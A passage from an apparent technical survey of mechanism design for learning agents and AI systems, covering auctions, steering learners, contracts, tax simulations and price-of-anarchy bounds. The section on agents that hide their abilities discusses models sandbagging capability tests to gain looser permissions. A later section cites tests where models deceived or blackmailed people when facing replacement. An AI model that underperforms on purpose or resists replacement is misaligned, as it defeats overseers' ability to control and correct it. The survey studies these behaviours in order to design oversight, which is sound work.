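Incentive compatibility protects the auction only against agents that misreport their values on their own. If the second-highest bidder agrees to stay silent, the price falls to 4 and the winner gains 6 instead of 3. The silent agent would have won nothing anyway, so any side payment below 3 leaves both better off at the seller's expense. The slot still goes to the agent that values it most, so the collusion hurts the operator only if it needs the revenue, which falls by 3. A minimum price of 6 would recover 2 of that, but the slot would go unsold if no agent valued it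 at 6 or more.

Many other rules do not require agents to report their values directly. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so agents bid less than the slot is worth to them. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, it is an equilibrium for each to bid half its value. A designer can get the same result by asking the bidders for their values and bidding half of each value on their behalf. Each bidder then does best by reporting its true value if the other does too, because the designer already lowers the bid as the bidder would have.

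The revelation principle generalises this step. If a set of rules produces some outcome in equilibrium, another set produces the same outcome with agents that report honestly. To find out what is achievable, a designer therefore needs to consider only rules under which honest reporting is an equilibrium, and if none of them works, no other rules will. The principle is limited in practice because agents must trust the designer to use their reports as promised, and because the new rules may have other equilibria besides honesty.

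### What no mechanism can do

Without payments, few rules make honesty always best for every agent. Some rules involve no chance, can select any of three or more outcomes, and let agents rank those outcomes in any order. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that such a rule makes honesty always best for everyone only if one agent dictates the result. For example, suppose nine agents vote on a maintenance time. Four prefer the morning, three the afternoon and two the evening, with the afternoon as the evening voters' second choice. If everyone votes honestly, the morning wins. If the two evening voters vote for the afternoon instead, it wins by five votes to four, which they prefer to the morning winning.

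The theorem does not apply to a choice between two outcomes, to settings with payments such as the auction, or to preferences with a known shape. For example, if each agent has an ideal limit on jobs per hour and likes other limits less the further they are from it, the designer can safely pick the median of the reported ideals, because an agent can move the median only away from its own ideal by misreporting.

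Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that payments have limits too. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, where either might value it more. If honesty must be an equilibrium, both must be free to walk away and no outsider adds money, then no mechanism can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more. Suppose the seller values the item at 4 and the buyer at 7. The buyer has no reason to understate its value if it pays the seller's 4, and the seller has no reason to overstate if it receives the buyer's 7, but somebody has to cover the difference of 3.

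The loss can be moderate. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the best mechanism without a subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 2.5, and it captures about 84% of the possible gains. An operator who runs a market between other people's agents can accept that loss or pay a subsidy to avoid it.

### Agents that can hide their abilities

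Textbook mechanism design usually assumes that the designer knows what agents can do but not what they want or know. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, drop that assumption. In their model, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it can obtain. The designer first commits to answering each possible report from the agent with a schedule of rewards or a set of permitted actions. A report can be anything the designer observes before granting access, such as a score on a capability test. After the agent reports and receives the designer's answer, it learns more about its situation and acts.

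In this model, an agent can deliberately fail a test it could pass, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot pass a test beyond its ability. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle still holds under this restriction, provided that agents are obedient as well as honest. The rules must also deter agents from combining dishonesty with disobedience, because an agent might pretend to be weak, obtain looser permissions and then use the abilities it hid.

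Their main example reduces the agent's task to choosing a number. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent sees it. The designer's loss is the squared distance between the agent's choice and the right number, but the agent wants to exceed the right number by a fixed amount, its bias b. The designer can cap the agent's choice. A tight cap restrains a biased agent but also stops it from choosing correctly when the right number is high. If the designer knows b, the best cap is 1 − b, or the highest number the agent can reach if that is lower.

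The table applies this rule to two models, one able to reach 0.6 and the other 0.9, which the designer considers equally likely.

| How bias varies with ability | Bias of weaker and stronger model | Best caps if the designer knew which model it faced | Best caps when the stronger model can sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| Rises | 0.1 and 0.45 | 0.6 and 0.55 | 0.6 and 0.6 |

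If more able models are less biased, the stronger model can earn a looser cap by showing its ability, and screening works perfectly. If more able models are more biased, the designer would like to give the stronger model a tighter cap, but that model can deliberately fail the test and get the weaker model's cap. The best the designer can do is give both the same cap, which makes the test useless. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If models of middling ability are the most biased, the best rule sets a common cap and loosens it for models that prove very high ability.

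These results assume that the designer knows how bias changes with ability. For advanced AI that relationship is disputed, so a developer cannot use the theorem to determine whether its tests will work. The claim that ability cannot be faked also needs checking in each case. A weak model whose training data included the answers can pass a test it should fail, and the designer would then give a loose cap to the wrong model.

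There is some evidence that models sandbag. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models deliberately underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that selection could produce the same pattern without any strategic understanding. If developers retrain models to correct only the misconduct they detect, misconduct that occurs when models are unobserved will survive.

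Asking agents questions is also useless when they differ only in bias and any agent can claim any bias. A single cap then works as well as any menu of caps, provided no possible bias exceeds that cap. The best cap is 1 − √(m² + σ²), where m is the designer's expected bias and σ is its standard deviation. A model with a known bias of 0.3 gets a cap of 0.7, and so does one with an expected bias of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Uncertainty about a model's aims therefore lowers its cap, just as bias does.

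### Rewards that depend on other agents

A designer with several agents can check their reports against one another. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, two agents each receive a private signal, High or Low. Half the time the state is 1 and both see High. Otherwise the state is 0, and one agent, chosen at random, sees Low. The designer wants both agents to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but the agents always prefer action 1.

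An agent that sees High thinks there is a two-thirds probability that the other agent also saw High. An agent that sees Low is certain that the other saw High. Each report therefore implies a forecast of the other agent's report, and the designer scores that forecast with a quadratic formula under which an honest forecast earns the most on average.

| Agent's own report | Score if the other reports High | Score if the other reports Low |
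|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent gets 2/9 more on average by reporting truthfully, whether it saw High or Low. An agent that saw High averages 5/9 by reporting High and 1/3 by reporting Low, while one that saw Low earns 1 by reporting Low and 7/9 by reporting High. The rest of the reward cancels the agents' preference for action 1 and puts an unlimited penalty on any action the designer did not recommend.

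Under the general theorem, this method can implement any behaviour the agents can physically carry out, if agents of different types hold different beliefs about one another. The proof requires free and unbounded rewards and a designer who knows what each type believes about the others.

The closer those beliefs are, the larger the rewards must be. If a lie could gain an agent 1 unit, the proof requires multiplying the scores in this example by 4.5. For two types whose forecasts differ by only five percentage points, the multiplier is 200. Large rewards cost nothing when they are numbers in a training program, but an operator who deals with other people's agents must pay in money or credit, so the theorem is more useful to someone who owns the agents.

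The example also has an equilibrium without honest reporting, in which one agent always reports High and the other always reports Low, whatever they see. Neither gains by switching alone, since the first would get −1 instead of 1/9 and the second 7/9 instead of 1. Their reports carry no information, so the designer gets the right actions only half the time. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that the intended outcome is one equilibrium, and they leave rules that deter collusion to future work.

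A simpler version has some experimental support. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) report that training language models on answers ranked by peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that deceptive training had removed. Their experiment was about truthful answers, which are easier to elicit than obedient actions.

With coupled rewards, one agent's reward depends on what another agent does. In the number-choosing task, suppose two agents have opposite biases of 0.3 and −0.3. Without coupling, each misses the right number by 0.3. The designer knows that the biases are opposite but not how large they are. If the designer subtracts 4.5 times the squared difference between the two choices from each agent's reward, each agent misses by 0.03 in equilibrium, and the designer's loss falls to a hundredth of what it was. A larger penalty reduces the error further.

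The method depends on knowing how the biases relate. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if the biases lie on a known curve, with one falling as the other rises, suitable rewards can bring the loss as close to zero as the designer likes. If the biases are actually 0.3 and −0.1, the same penalty leaves errors of 0.12 and 0.08, and a heavier one pushes both agents towards an error of 0.1, their average bias. If both biases are 0.3, the agents agree and the penalty changes nothing. This is likely to happen with two copies of one model.

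A third possibility is to let a weaker agent (the monitor) choose the rules for a stronger one (the actor) whose bias it can observe. The monitor may be biased too, so giving it more power does not always help. If the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the actor's is either 0.3 or zero, the formulas for this setup imply that plain approval or rejection works best when the actor is biased less than about 9% of the time. Between about 9% and 12%, it is better to let the monitor choose which actions to permit, and above about 12%, to let it set the actor's rewards.

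### Contracts between learning agents

Agents can also set payments among themselves. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before a game begins, and any other agent can veto it. The contract transfers reward between agents according to what they do, and the transfers always sum to zero. Agents can't break the contract because the program changes their rewards automatically.

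Their simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under the proposed contract, a defector transfers 1.5 to the other player, so a lone defector and its partner each get −1.5. Each player now does better by cooperating, getting −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates, and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both agents accept the contract because without it they would each end up with −2.

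Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this works in every Markov game whose state and actions are fully visible, if the agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts. Every equilibrium that does not rely on threats an agent would not carry out then maximises the agents' total reward. This is because the agent proposing the contract only needs to leave the others as well off as they would be without one. It keeps the whole gain, so it proposes the contract that makes the total as large as possible.

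The server example shows how unequal the result can be. Without a contract, all ten agents may each wait an hour, and the best arrangement would save 2.5 hours in total. After payments, a proposer could leave the other nine no better off than if they had each waited an hour, and take the full benefit of the 2.5 hours saved for itself. That may not matter within one company's fleet of robots, but it would matter among competitors. Letting several agents make proposals does not solve the problem, because the proof then fails and the result can be inefficient.

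In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts produced the best total reward in the prisoner's dilemma. Standard learning programs struggled in harder games, having to learn which contract to propose while still learning how to behave under each one. These games included the river-cleaning game that Hughes and colleagues used, where the contract paid a cleaner for each piece of waste and the other agents shared the cost. Agents trained first on random contracts, and only then on proposing and accepting them, did at least as well as a central controller in almost all the complex games.

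The exception was a harvesting game whose two agents hardly met and did best when trained separately. The researchers also designed the contracts in the experiments by hand, each with a single adjustable number. If agents had different owners, someone would have to hold the money and verify the agents' actions, and might also need to impose sanctions.

### Paying learners to settle on a chosen equilibrium

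When a game has several equilibria, a designer may only need to pay agents until they settle on the one the designer wants. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, call this the steering problem. They assume only that agents are no-regret learners, meaning each agent's average regret falls towards zero. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the target is an equilibrium in which every agent plays one fixed action. The designer pays each agent as follows, where α is a small bonus.

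| The agent's action | All others play the target | Someone else deviates |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the target | α | 1 + α |
| Plays anything else | 0 | 0 |

The payment of 1 covers any loss an agent could suffer by playing the target when others do not. If the others do play it, the agent cannot gain by deviating, because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus of α breaks any tie. Playing the target is better by at least α whatever the others do, so each deviation adds at least α to an agent's regret. An agent with low regret can therefore deviate only rarely. Once everyone complies, the designer pays each agent only α.

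A smaller α lowers the payments for compliance but allows more deviations. Zhang, Farina and colleagues balance these effects by setting α = √ε, where ε = 4nR/T for n agents, each with total regret of at most R over T rounds. They prove that the average payment per agent is then at most 2√ε, and that the same bound applies to the distance between actual play and the target. With ten agents and R = √T, the bound is 0.4 after a million rounds and 0.1 after 256 million. Multiplying the number of rounds by 16 halves the bound on the average payment but multiplies the bound on total payments by eight.

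In general, no fixed total budget is enough to steer learning agents away from a bad equilibrium. A fixed sum can make that equilibrium unattractive in only a limited number of rounds. The agents can ignore the payments in those rounds because a learner's total regret may grow without limit as long as its average regret vanishes.

Steering cannot hold the ten agents at the optimum of five users, because that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Small payments could move them from ten users to nine, which cuts the total wait from 10 hours to 9.1. Keeping five agents off the shared server requires permanent payments, such as 0.45 hours' worth per round to each agent that uses its private server. This costs 2.25 hours' worth per round and saves 2.5 hours of waiting. A toll on the shared server gives agents the same incentive and raises money, but the operator can charge one only if it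 controls access.

Games with many moves are harder. If the designer sees only what the agents do, and not what they would have done at points they never reached, no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for every game. In most of the games tested, though, a small limit of 8 or less brought a standard type of learner exactly to the target. The designer may also need to send each agent private recommendations to reach an equilibrium in which agents must randomise.

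The method requires the designer to know the game, including every agent's payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to discover those payoffs through payments. The designer keeps adjusting the payments to minimise the agent's total reward, while the agent tries to increase it. On average, the payments settle where they cancel the agent's preferences, so if an agent prefers one action by 0.4, the designer ends up offering 0.4 more for the other. Raising a payment until the agent switches does not work, because a learning agent also reacts to payments it received earlier.

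Learning what the agents want takes many rounds. The number of rounds needed grows as a power of the number of joint actions. Ten agents choosing between two servers have 1,024 joint actions, and twenty have more than a million. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) presents a method that updates its recommendations to the agents while it is still learning what they want. Its average payment per round also approaches zero, though total spending may keep growing.

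All these guarantees require the agents to have low regret. The theorems don't apply to the twenty agents that swing together between the servers, because their regret never falls. They might not apply to an LLM agent that follows written instructions either, but an operator can check this by measuring the agent's regret.

### LLM teams as principals and agents

In many LLM systems, a supervising agent assigns parts of a task to other agents and combines their answers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares the supervisor to an employer who cannot see everything the staff know or do. Economists call this employer the principal. The principal faces adverse selection when an agent hides its characteristics before being hired, and moral hazard when an agent hides its actions afterwards.

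The standard remedy for moral hazard is to pay for results. In one example, an employer cannot see whether a miner is working hard, but hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one-third to two-thirds. Under a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to make the effort. A $100 bonus for finding gold gives the miner a reason, and raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

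The comparison holds only if there are both hidden information and conflicting goals. Hidden information is plausible, since each agent has its own context and tools, and a supervisor that read everything would save little by delegating. For conflicting goals, Rauba and colleagues rely mainly on tests in which models deceived or blackmailed people when the models faced replacement or could not otherwise reach their goals. Those tests show that such conflicts can arise, but not that they are common in ordinary teams of agents, where an agent may instead fail because it misunderstood the task.

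It is also unclear what serves as the wage. Rauba and colleagues concede that a contract is not well defined for language models, and they suggest treating deployment as the moment of hiring. They respond to doubts about the models' rationality by arguing that developers train them to optimise objectives. But a bonus that is only a number in a prompt affects a model's behaviour only if training has made the model respond to such numbers. Bergemann and colleagues are more cautious, saying that preferences may be just a compact description of consistent choices and can depend on the prompt.

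Permissions need much weaker assumptions than payments. A spending cap limits an agent whatever its goals, and a toll can work even if the agent itself does not respond to money, because its owner can see the bill and rewrite its instructions. The economic comparison is therefore most convincing for agents with different owners who gain or lose real money. For a team of agents with a single owner, the comparison is a hypothesis that Rauba and colleagues, whose position paper has no experiments, do not test. An owner can easily test it by changing the stated payment while keeping the task the same. If the agents' behaviour does not change, better instructions and checks on their work will probably achieve more than a better contract.

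## Choosing the objective and searching for rules by simulation

A designer can set a toll well but choose the wrong objective for it. So far, the objective in the server example has been the lowest total wait, which leaves five agents waiting half an hour and the other five a full hour. A designer who also cares about equality may prefer another arrangement, which needs a different toll. A short calculation gives the right toll for ten agents and two servers, but in larger systems designers often have to search for rules by testing them on simulated agents.

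### What to maximise

In a single round, the longest wait does not help the designer choose, because it is one hour however many agents use the shared server. Equality does vary. A common measure is one minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe income inequality:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is what agent i receives and N is the number of agents. E is 1 if all agents receive the same amount, and close to 0 if one agent among many receives everything. The table applies it to the hours each agent saves compared with using its private server.

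| Agents on the shared server | Total wait (hours) | Total saved (hours) | Equality of savings | Saved × equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.44 |
| 7 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Total wait is lowest with five users, but a designer who scores outcomes by multiplying the hours saved by how equally they are shared would choose seven. The toll would then be about 0.25 hours, instead of 0.45 for five users.

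The score also depends on what the designer measures and for how long. If R is each agent's wait instead of its saving, the equality score for five users is 0.83, not 0.5. A rota that picks a different five users each round doesn't change the total wait, but over many rounds it makes equality perfect and cuts the longest average wait to 0.75 hours.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argue in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that no single number adequately describes a system of agents whose interests partly conflict. They studied a game in which agents collect apples, which regrow faster when other apples are nearby. An area that agents strip bare stays bare until the next run. Agents can also hit each other with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps. The researchers used four measures, where T is the number of steps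 in a run.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σᵢ Rᵢ / T | Apples that all the agents collect per step |
| Equality | E, as above | How evenly the agents share the apples |
| Sustainability | Σᵢ tᵢ / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects an apple | How late in the run the agents are still collecting |
| Peace | (NT − steps that agents spend removed) / T | Average number of agents in play |

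These measures moved in different directions during training. For about the first 900 runs, agents learned to find apples and stopped using the beam, so peace rose. They then became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the supply, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 runs, efficiency and sustainability recovered because the agents had learned to remove one another, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. Peace declined as a result. A designer who measured only efficiency would not have seen that it depended on fighting.

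Each measure also leaves something out. Sustainability measures when agents collect apples but not how many, so a run in which every agent collects only one apple, at the last step, gets the highest possible score.

### Learning rewards from ranked runs

These measures score a whole run, but a learning agent needs a reward for each action. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, train a neural network to supply one. The training data are complete runs by the agents, of which the program stores up to 5,000. A formula such as efficiency determines which of two runs is better, and the network learns to assign rewards to individual actions so that the better run has the higher total. If its rewards for runs x and y add up to s_x and s_y, it gives x a probability of

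exp(s_x) / (exp(s_x) + exp(s_y))

of being the better run. A lead of 1, for example, means a probability of 73%. Pairs with a larger gap in the original measure count for more in training. The agents learn from the network's rewards instead of from the apples they eat, and their new runs become further training data.

Caftory and colleagues tested two versions of the learned reward on the apple game with five agents. The first adds up the rewards of all the agents in a run, while the second treats each agent's record separately and gives it the ranking of the whole run. Agents trained by a standard learning program and rewarded for their own apples destroyed the supply and never recovered. With either version of the learned reward, agents came to harvest sustainably. In the first version, the network learned to give a lower reward for eating an isolated apple, but the second version showed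 no such difference. Equality also declined under the second version when efficiency was the only objective, but using efficiency multiplied by equality kept equality high without reducing efficiency.

The network learns how to reward actions, but a formula still ranks the runs, so the network does not learn what the designer wants. Human judges would be less consistent than the formula. The evidence comes from one game with similar agents and five training runs per setting. Caftory and colleagues found that an older learning program eventually recovered without the new rewards, so the choice of program explains part of the contrast. They compared their method only with individual rewards, so the results do not show whether it improves on a team or difference reward.

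### How a two-level search works

After choosing an objective, a designer can search for rules at two levels. An outer algorithm proposes a rule, such as a toll, and simulated agents learn under it until their behaviour settles. The program scores the outcome, and the outer algorithm uses the score to choose its next proposal. On the shared server, a toll of 0.15 hours leaves eight users and a total wait of 8.4 hours. A toll of 0.35 leaves six users and 7.6 hours, 0.45 leaves five and 7.5 hours, and 0.55 leaves four and 7.6 hours. The search would therefore settle on a toll near 0.45 without using the formula for the waits.

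This is a black-box search because the outer algorithm receives only the scores, not information about how the agents learn. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison et al., 2019) uses Bayesian optimisation for the outer level. This method estimates the score for every possible setting and the uncertainty of each estimate, then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. This reduces the number of trials, each of which requires training the whole population again.

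Mguni and colleagues tested the method on a simplified section of London's road network with 8 junctions and 13 roads. After 150 trials, it had placed tolls on three roads and substantially reduced congestion. In a second test, 2,000 agents each chose where to locate, as freelance taxi drivers do, and the search found incentives that brought their distribution close to the designer's target.

The proof that the method converges covers only Markov potential games. In these games, whenever an agent gains by changing its policy, a single function rises by exactly the amount of that gain. Many congestion problems, including the server example, have this property. The method also needs a good approximation of what the agents want, as does a toll set by hand.

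### Using the way agents learn

A search can use fewer trials if it knows how each agent updates its policy. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, let a planner look one learning step ahead. If θᵢ are the numbers that define agent i's policy, and the agent's next update changes them by Δθᵢ, the collective objective V becomes approximately

V(θ) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV(θ),

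where ∇ᵢV is the rate at which V changes with agent i's policy. Incentives do not appear in V directly, but they alter each Δθᵢ. The planner therefore adjusts them to push the agents' updates in the direction that raises V.

Suppose each of the ten agents uses the shared server with probability 0.8, which gives an average total wait of 8.56 hours. Each agent lowers its probability in proportion to how much using the server costs it, at a learning rate of 0.1. Raising the toll by 0.1 hours then makes every agent's next probability 0.01 lower than it would have been, and cuts the average total wait by about 0.05 hours. The planner can calculate this effect before the agents have settled, but only if they change their behaviour gradually. If each agent always uses a single server, a small change in the toll usually has no effect, and a black-box search is more suitable.

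Baumann and colleagues tested their planner on a prisoner's dilemma, where it raised the probability of mutual cooperation after training from 0.004% to 98.7%. The planner soon had to intervene very little, because it switched from rewarding cooperation to punishing defection, which had become rare. But when the researchers turned it off and the agents kept learning, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%. In a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, mutual cooperation remained at 99.6% after the planner was turned off, because it is an equilibrium of that game even without the planner. When the planner had to estimate the agents' values from their play, it achieved only 61.3% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

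*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended this idea to games with many moves. Its planner adjusts the incentives each time the agents update, using new runs that reflect the update. In one test, an agent earned 10 for leaving through a door, but only if two of the five agents pulled a lever, which carried a penalty of 1 each. The planner found the best solution, which is to give those two slightly more than 1 each. The other three then earn 30 together, leaving about 26 after subtracting the penalties and incentives.

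A planner that used ordinary reinforcement learning solved the problem in only one of eight attempts, and that attempt used the same random seed as the tuning runs. Payments in one run affect the agents' behaviour only in later runs, after the agents have learned from them. An ordinary planner attributes the current run's results to that run's payments, so it cannot identify which payments worked. The method of Yang and colleagues avoids this error, but it needs either a model that imitates the agents or access to their internal parameters, which an owner has but a market operator usually does not.

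### Taxing a simulated economy

The best-known two-level search used ordinary reinforcement learning at both levels. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated an economy in which four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. The agents differed in skill, which the planner could not observe. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner set a tax rate for each income bracket. It divided the revenue equally among the agents.

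Training the agents and the planner at once is unstable, because every change in taxes alters what the agents should learn. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs first and taxes later. They also began with highly random tax rates, so that the agents learned to respond to many tax systems before the planner started to optimise.

They compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In an economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner reproduced the formula's result. In the richer economy with four agents, it beat the formula by 8% on a weighted sum of the agents' utilities and by 12% on productivity multiplied by equality. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

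The formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to taxes does not affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, higher taxes on the most skilled builder reduced its purchases of materials, which lowered the incomes of the agents that sold them.

Agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. The planner's rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years has 222 coins taxed at those rates, but if it earns all 300 in the second year, only 121 are. Nobody had programmed this strategy, and the planner's gains already account for its effects.

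Later results were less favourable. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary planner on a smaller map, and it failed to beat a version of the US federal tax schedule even with taxes phased in. Their own method did better in most runs, but training it exposed a weakness in the objective, productivity multiplied by equality. Early in training, the planner taxed skilled agents until incomes were almost equal. Equality rose at once, while productivity took longer to respond, so the score jumped before output collapsed. The planner later changed its rates and productivity recovered, but a designer who had stopped training at the early peak would have adopted the tax that caused the collapse.

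*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the objective and on which responses the simulation allows. If simulated workers cannot emigrate or hide income, for example, the search may select a tax that drives real workers to do so. Zheng and colleagues say that their results are not ready for real policy.

### Letting participants vote on the rules

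A designer who does not want to choose a formula can ask the participants instead. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used votes as the objective. In each round, groups of four people decided how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a set of rules divided it among them. One player received 10 coins per round and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. With equal division, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, and so ends up with the most coins by contributing nothing.

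The researchers recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A reinforcement learning program then searched for the division that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played under the resulting rules and a rival set, then voted on which to use in a last paid game. The researchers used the data from these votes to improve the simulated players before searching again.

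| Rival rules | Votes for the learned rules |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Decisions by people who had trained for an hour and earned money per vote | 63.3% |

The learned rules mostly rewarded players based on the fraction of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. In the most unequal groups, these rules were no more popular than the third rival in the table.

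When votes are the objective, a majority can vote for rules that exploit a minority, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. This happened in a small simulation with language models in *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025). Two of three workers kept electing each other to set taxes, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

### Language models as workers and planners

The main experiments of Karten and colleagues used 100 workers and a planner, all run by the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker had a short biography and chose its hours of work, while the planner proposed tax rates after reading the results of earlier ones. The model was not retrained during the experiments. Its prompts included past results and could also include guidance on whether a worker should work more or less. The workers' responses are therefore weak evidence of how LLM agents would behave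 without such guidance.

The planner needed tax years long enough for workers to adapt. It achieved 62.3% of the best attainable social welfare with 8-step tax years and 90% with 128-step years. In a test with the seven US tax brackets, its schedule raised welfare by 93% over current US rates, but a schedule from a direct search raised it by 114%. Karten and colleagues describe their results as an improvement on Saez's taxes, but the Saez schedule scored higher in both of their main comparisons. It had an advantage, because the search for it started from the planner's solution. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a planner based on a language model beat the Saez tax in a different simulation. Such comparisons seem to depend heavily on the simulated economy and on how researchers calculate the baseline.

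Rules for LLM agents are often written in words, so the outer algorithm has no numbers to adjust. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes that a language model read the rules, the strategies agents might use to attack them and the resulting losses, and suggest changes to the wording. The model's criticism guides the search for better rules, as a gradient does in a numerical search.

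Rules tuned on one language model may not work on another. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) compares simulated markets with the same agents and payoffs but different rules of exchange. Changing the rules altered the results about as much as large differences between model families did. Outcomes under the continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can make offers at any time, depended strongly on the model. A designer tuning this kind of market therefore needs to repeat the search, or at least the scoring, when the agents switch to a new model.

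### When real agents learn differently

The main weakness of every two-level search is that it optimises rules for the simulated agents. Suppose a search finds the toll of 0.45 hours with agents that switch servers one at a time. If the real agents all react at once to the previous round, they overshoot despite the toll, and the total wait is 10 hours in every round instead of the 7.5 hours in the simulation. A search using agents that react this way would have found that no toll helps.

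Koster and colleagues tested this weakness by repeating their search with simulated players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When starting amounts were unequal, the resulting rules paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. In this condition, 57.2% of participants preferred the rules tuned to players that imitated people. When all four players started with the same amount, the two sets of rules were about equally popular. A designer may therefore not notice errors in the simulated agents until they test conditions in which those errors matter.

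One remedy is to train simulated participants to imitate the real ones. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, for a shared resource that survives only if people return part of what they receive. A program trained on the simulated players increased real players' earnings by being more generous when resources were plentiful and temporarily giving less to those who returned little. But the simulated players imitate past behaviour, and real participants may respond differently to rules they have never seen.

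A designer can also learn from the real agents while the rules are in force. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a principal first estimates the smallest payments that make a learning agent choose the desired actions, then uses them to steer it. Under the model's assumptions, the average loss of welfare per round approaches zero. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends such learning to several agents whose preferences the designer does not know. It proves that estimates from their noisy responses converge to the true preferences, even as the incentives change. The proof assumes that the system responds linearly and the agents' objectives are quadratic, which is plausible for some control problems but harder to defend for LLM agents. Early mistakes can also harm real users when learning happens in operation, so it is best used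 to correct rules that have already done well against several kinds of simulated agent.

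## Proving limits on how bad the outcome can be

A proof can limit how bad the result can be without predicting what the agents will do. It can cover every agent that meets a stated condition, including agents that nobody has built yet, whereas simulation tests rules only against the agents that the designer simulates. The limit applies as long as the condition holds in the real system.

### Limits that need only low regret

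Tim Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* sets out a general way to prove such limits. Take any two joint outcomes, s and s*. Imagine that each agent switches alone to its part in s*, while the others carry on as in s. If Cᵢ is agent i's cost and C is the total cost, a game is (λ, μ)-smooth when

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s)

for every s and s*, with fixed numbers λ > 0 and μ < 1. The left side adds up what the agents would pay after these separate switches. Small values of λ and μ mean that no agent's cost depends too heavily on what the others do.

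The limit follows in a few lines. Let s* be the cheapest outcome, C̄ the average total cost over many rounds, and rᵢ agent i's average regret. Always playing its part in s* is one of the fixed actions agent i could have chosen, so its average cost is at most rᵢ more than that action would have cost. Adding this up over the agents and applying smoothness in every round gives

C̄ ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C̄ + Σᵢ rᵢ,

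and therefore

C̄ ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)] C(s*) + (Σᵢ rᵢ)/(1 − μ).

The last term falls to zero as the agents' average regret does. The bound holds even if the agents never settle into an equilibrium and the designer doesn't know how they learn. No agent has any regret in a Nash equilibrium, so λ/(1 − μ) is also an upper bound on the price of anarchy.

In a congestion game, agents choose among resources whose delay depends on the number of users. If x users cause a delay of ax + b, where a and b are not negative, the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives a limit of 5/2. The proof compares the z agents that use a resource with the y agents that would use it in the optimum. If any one of those y agents switched to it alone, the resource would have at most z + 1 users. The inequality y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z² holds for all whole numbers y and z.

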